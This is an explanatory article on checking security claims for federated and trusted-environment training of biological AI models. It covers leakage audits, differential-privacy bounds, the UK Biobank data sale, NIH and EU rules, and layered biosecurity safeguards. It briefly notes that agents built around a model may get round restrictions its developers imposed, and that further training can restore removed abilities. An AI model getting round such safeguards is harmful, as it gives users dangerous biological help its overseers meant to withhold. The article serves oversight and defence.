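Hanke's group would begin earlier, by reviewing the risks and benefits before anyone trains the model. They think this is realistic for biological models because developers often build one for a specific purpose. The members of a federation have to agree on a task before the first round, so reviewers could ask then whether every member should have the resulting capability. If the risks were high, the benefits small and no safeguard adequate, the reviewers could recommend that nobody build the model.

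## What must a security claim about a federated biological pipeline show?

Anyone reviewing a proposed federation has to rely largely on what its organisers say about security, and they could call almost any design "privacy-preserving". To make a claim that a reviewer can check, they need to answer five questions:

1. What are they protecting: the records, facts about the dataset, or the model's capability?
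2. Whom are they protecting it from?
3. At which stage does the protection apply: training, storage, release or later use?
4. What mechanism provides it?
5. Who tested it, how, and what did they find?

The three enzyme laboratories might answer, "During training, someone who can read everything on the aggregator can't rebuild our enzyme sequences, because secure aggregation shows the aggregator only the sum of our updates. An outside team with that access tried to rebuild 300 sequences and failed every time." This claim doesn't cover attacks by a partner laboratory, which holds the model, or by a server that departs from the protocol.

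A reviewer can also calculate which success rates 300 failed attempts make unlikely. If each attempt succeeded with probability $p$, the chance of 300 failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 1%, so a success rate above 1% is unlikely. In general, $n$ failures and no successes rule out rates above roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If the laboratories hold 100,000 sequences, a 1% rate would still mean 1,000 rebuilt sequences. The calculation applies only to the attack the team tried and the kind of sequence it picked. Knolle's group found that a few medical records were far more exposed than the average, so a random sample could miss the vulnerable ones.

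Kotevska and colleagues also want a project to justify its controls with evidence, and would treat any gap as something to fix or as a reason not to expand yet.

### "Data never leave the site"

This claim concerns only the records. The organisers should say which kind of federated learning they mean, because Google's newer design uploads encrypted training data to its servers. They should also list everything that leaves each site, including performance figures and outputs.

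Each site also runs training code that someone else wrote, and faulty or malicious code could send out records. Traffic logs would show how much data left, but not what was in an encrypted message, so somebody has to review the code. If every site does its own review, the sites duplicate work and apply uneven standards. A single central reviewer becomes a bottleneck, and every site has to trust it. Kotevska's group prefer a system in which developers and reviewers sign each program and each site decides whose signatures to accept, though there are no shared standards for this yet.

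A security claim can easily overlook older copies of the data. In 2024, UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data from about half a million volunteers, moved to a system in which scientists analyse the data on its own platform. But many research groups still hold individual participants' data that they exported earlier, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. A hospital that joins a federation may similarly have shared its records with partners for years. Even if the claim were true of the federation, someone could still steal the records from those partners.

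### "Updates are private"

A site's update may be hidden from the aggregator but not from the other sites, and protection that works for one round may fail over fifty rounds. Organisers who rely on secure aggregation should therefore say how many sites take part, how many would have to collude to expose another site's update, and whether sites join or leave during training.

Organisers who rely on differential privacy should report ε and δ for the whole project, and whether the guarantee covers a record, a group of related records or a site. An outsider can then test the claim. The limit on membership tests given earlier can be rearranged as

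$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}\right)$$

Suppose the laboratories report an ε of 1, and an auditor's test detects 10% of the training records with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If δ is close to zero, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Unless the auditor tested too few records and got this result by chance, the laboratories have made a mistake, perhaps in the code that adds the noise. If the test had shown only that ε was at least 0.5, the result would be consistent with the claim, but a better attack might still refute it. An audit can only set a lower bound on leakage, so the laboratories need a proof to establish an upper bound.

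Without differential privacy, organisers can support a security claim only with tests, and the tests have to suit the data. A consortium training on DNA or protein sequences would probably have to commission its own tests, since no one seems to have published an attempt to reconstruct sequences from model updates.

#### Auditing large systems

Such tests are hardest to run on the largest models. The US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, first practised federated training with Llama 3 language models of 1, 8 and 70 billion weights. They continued training the models on public scientific papers, split evenly between the three sites. This was a sensible way to test the software before using it on confidential data, but the papers contained no confidential information that the models could leak.

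In September 2026, Kotevska's group described measuring leakage from shared weights as "unvalidated at frontier scale". Nobody has shown that the available audits would measure leakage accurately in systems that large. The group doesn't claim that these systems leak badly.

Cost is probably part of the reason. Training 200 models on each dataset, as Knolle's group did, would be far too expensive if each model had 70 billion weights. An auditor could instead plant test strings in the training data, as Nemecek's group did, which needs only one training run. But the model may retain planted strings better or worse than it retains rare real records. Secrecy is another obstacle, since nobody outside the weapons laboratories can reproduce their classified work.

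Kotevska's group also consider it unproven at this scale that investigators could trace a leak to the participant responsible. They cite a watermarking method that traced leaked models almost perfectly, but the test used ten participants and small photographs. Even a perfect watermark would identify the source only after the model had leaked.

### "The model is safe to share"

This statement combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that nobody can recover the training data from the finished model. Membership and extraction tests can support this claim, particularly if they focus on the rarest records. The second is that the model would not give its recipients a dangerous ability, which no privacy test can show.

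Reviewers need to test the combined model, because assessing each site's data separately isn't enough to settle the second claim. Kotevska's group describe another project in which four US supercomputer centres trained a 7-billion-weight language model on chemistry tasks. Each centre had a different speciality, such as reactions or predicting molecular properties. After eight rounds, the shared model's error on test questions had fallen from 1.39 to 0.37, and it consistently beat the models that the centres had trained alone. A review of any one centre's data would have underestimated this result.

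They also need to test the model with the tools people will use alongside it. *From capability uplift to capability governance*, an article from August 2026, proposes judging whether data, models and other components together produce new "speed, scale, access, or autonomy". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that software agents built around a model may provide help that its developers had restricted in the model itself. Recipients of the weights can also train the model further, which can restore at least part of an ability that developers tried to leave out. Testing only the model as released would miss both problems.

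What a security claim must show also depends on who receives the model and in what form. It is much easier to show that a model is safe for 50 verified vaccine researchers to query than to show that it is safe to publish. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes sorting tools by risk, setting criteria for legitimate users and verifying who they are. NTI argues that this also makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans a similar system for its pandemic-preparedness platform, in which access depends on how easily someone could misuse the data or tool.

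### How a trusted research environment works

A federation sends the model to the data, whereas in a trusted research environment, approved users bring their analysis code to data held in one secure facility.

Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, describe the rules that most such facilities follow, known as the Five Safes. The UK's Office for National Statistics developed them in 2003:

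- Safe people: only trained and accredited researchers get access.
- Safe projects: each use of the data is ethical and benefits the public.
- Safe data: staff remove names and other direct identifiers, and provide no more data than the project needs.
- Safe settings: the work happens on secure, controlled computers.
- Safe outputs: staff check results before anyone can take them out.

A researcher studying which enzymes tolerate heat would apply with a named project and sign an agreement limiting what she may do. She would then log in to an isolated computer, where she could install only approved software, and run her program. To take out a table of averages, she would submit it to what operators call an airlock. *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*, published by Our Future Health, a large British health study, explains that nothing leaves until a qualified member of staff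 has checked and approved it.

#### Where checking fails

In April 2026, someone offered UK Biobank data for sale on the Chinese marketplace Alibaba. Ministers told parliament that accredited institutions had obtained the data legitimately and that it was then misused. Jefferson and Smith write that UK Biobank's platform had made its setting more secure, but the organisation had not finished building a system to check outputs. It relied more on researchers' contracts than on technical controls. An oversight report later recommended that the platform automatically block every download of individual participants' data, and UK Biobank accepted the report's recommendations.

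The episode is a reason not to accept the label "trusted research environment" as evidence of security. Jefferson and Smith report that the UK has about 100 such facilities and no mandatory accreditation to hold them to the same standard, though Scotland has its own scheme. They want independent accreditation and more investment. Jefferson directs DARE UK, a programme that helped develop a standard design for these facilities, so she has a stake in the matter. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that oversight must continue after a researcher gets access, and that institutions must be accountable for what later happens to the data.

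#### Training AI models inside one

Staff can read a table of averages and notice that one row describes a single patient, but nobody can check millions of model weights that way. Jefferson and Smith report that the vast majority of UK facilities still check outputs by hand, so most are poorly equipped to approve a trained model for release.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a ban on exporting raw weights after training on the most hazardous data, which would avoid this problem. They would also extend output checks to biosecurity, so that staff could block dangerous sequences or laboratory instructions as well as personal information. Some models could be exported, but only after safety evaluations and only if their developers accepted conditions on how people may use them.

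They recommend that a facility store summaries of sequences, such as embeddings, instead of the raw sequences where feasible. But *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* reconstructed sequences from the embeddings of three genomic models, so a facility should test whether sequences can be recovered from its summaries before treating them as safer.

Bloomfield's group acknowledge that such facilities are expensive, especially with enough computing power for large AI models. They suggest partnerships with big cloud companies, and public money to build a platform that small laboratories could use for a fee. They also worry about delay, because the committees that control access to NIH's human genetic data can take months, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. The group would guarantee a fast decision and an appeal to a neutral body.

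### Four designs compared

A consortium with sensitive biological data could choose among the following designs. The drawbacks and points of trust listed are typical but vary between projects.

| Design | What stays contained | What can still get out | Main costs | Who could undo it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation alone | Raw records | Information in the updates, facts about the data, the shared model | Matching data formats and running software at every site | The aggregator's operator for updates; any member for the model |
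| Federation with privacy tools | Records and, depending on the tools, individual updates | Usually the shared model and its capability | More computing, a less accurate model if there is noise, harder checks for poisoning | Any member who holds the model; a serious flaw in shared privacy code |
| Trusted research environment | Records, and the weights if the facility bars their export | Approved results and whatever users remember | A secure facility with enough computing power, staff, delays | The facility's operator, or a careless output checker |
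| Federation between trusted research environments | Records in each facility, and the weights if every facility bars their export | Approved results, and information in the updates passing between facilities | The cost of every facility, plus links between them | Any one facility's operator for the weights |

Federation between facilities limits how many records a single breach can expose, but it can make losing the model more likely. Suppose a consortium has five facilities, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 9.6%. A single breach exposes only that facility's share of the records, whereas a breach of a central archive could expose them all. But if every facility holds a full copy of the model, any breach exposes all of the weights, so losing the model is nearly five times as likely as it would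 be if only one facility held it. The consortium could keep the model at one facility after training, but the others would still need a copy or an encrypted substitute during training.

The updates would also have to pass through each facility's airlock in every round. Staff couldn't check them by hand, so the facilities would need an automatic channel that carries only approved messages. A ban on exporting weights would forbid this traffic if applied strictly. The facilities could treat themselves as one enclosure and enforce the ban at its outer edge, but then they would all have to meet the strictest facility's standard.

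The extra expense of federation makes sense when law or ownership prevents the records from moving to one place. Otherwise, a single well-run facility makes more sense because it is simpler to inspect and keeps fewer copies of the model.

### What official guidance requires of trained models

Regulators and funders have written much more about models trained on people's data than about models trained on pathogen data, and they disagree about how to judge them.

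NIH classifies a generative model by its training data, so its rule for models trained on controlled-access human genomes applies no matter how little a model leaks in tests. Approved users may continue to train such models and may ask to renew an expiring project to keep using one. They may not enter the genomes into public AI tools. NIH issued these interim rules in March 2025 and promised further guidance.

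European regulators look at what someone could get out of the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting those data, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Regulators decide this case by case, considering every means someone is reasonably likely to use. IMY's caution about the Swedish heart-failure project fits this approach. A federation could satisfy European regulators with strong enough evidence, but good test results alone would not exempt it from NIH's rule.

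These rules draw on NIST, the US standards agency, mainly for computer security. Since 25 January 2025, NIH has required institutions that hold its controlled-access genomic data to follow NIST's SP 800-171, according to the University of Delaware's *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025). This standard covers how institutions protect sensitive information on their computers. Meeting it shows that those computers are harder to break into, but does not measure what a model or a model update reveals. NIST's guidelines on differential privacy are more useful for measuring that.

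NIH's draft policy of December 2025 would require archives of controlled human data to review each request in advance, check the requester's identity, restrict sharing with certain countries and use a security standard such as NIST's. The agency also asked for advice on imputation servers, which fill in missing parts of a person's genome by comparing it with a reference collection. On one existing server, users upload their data and receive encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days. Users benefit from the reference genomes without getting a copy, just as people can use a closed-weight model without getting its weights. NIH wants operators to protect the reference data against attacks designed for such servers. The comment period closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH published its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) in April.

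The UK government issued guidance in July 2026 on how the main holders of human genomic data should give approved users access. In *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the Health Research Authority welcomes the guidance's reliance on secure data environments, the Five Safes and controls on access from abroad.

These rules protect patients and research volunteers. NIH's revised genomic policy would cover only human data, so pathogen genomes would fall under the agency's general data-sharing policy. A federation could therefore face strict controls on a model of patients' genomes and much looser ones on a model of viruses.

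Bloomfield's group would fill this gap with an independent Pathogen Data Board, whose rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. The group wants clear rules because, under existing US policy, scientists must judge what is "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, a standard it considers too vague. Its own definitions of the Biosecurity Data Levels use the same phrase, so the Board would have to replace it with specifics such as virus families and quantities of data.

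### Layered safeguards

In November 2026, an international team led by University Medical Center Mainz called for safeguards around AI systems that design biological sequences. According to idw's *AI in Medicine and Biology* (2026), an announcement on a German science news service, lead researcher Maximilian Sprang and his colleagues want these safeguards at every stage from the training data to the manufacture of biological products. Their proposal came out of a three-day workshop a year earlier with 20 experts in fields including biology, AI, ethics and politics.

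They recommend tiered access to sensitive pathogen data and risk reviews by funding agencies before projects begin. They want developers to assess their models throughout their use, ideally with independent experts. They also recommend identity checks, better tracking of equipment that can make genetic material, and more binding rules for providers, but warn against blanket restrictions. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise holds that no single layer of protection is sufficient, and recommends adding screening of DNA orders.

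Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of misuse attempts let through one attempt in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same weakness defeats all three.

A federation's privacy tools help protect its records from theft. A consortium that also wants to guard against members misusing the model would have to restrict access to the weights, check who uses the model, have outsiders test what it can do, and rely on DNA manufacturers to screen orders.
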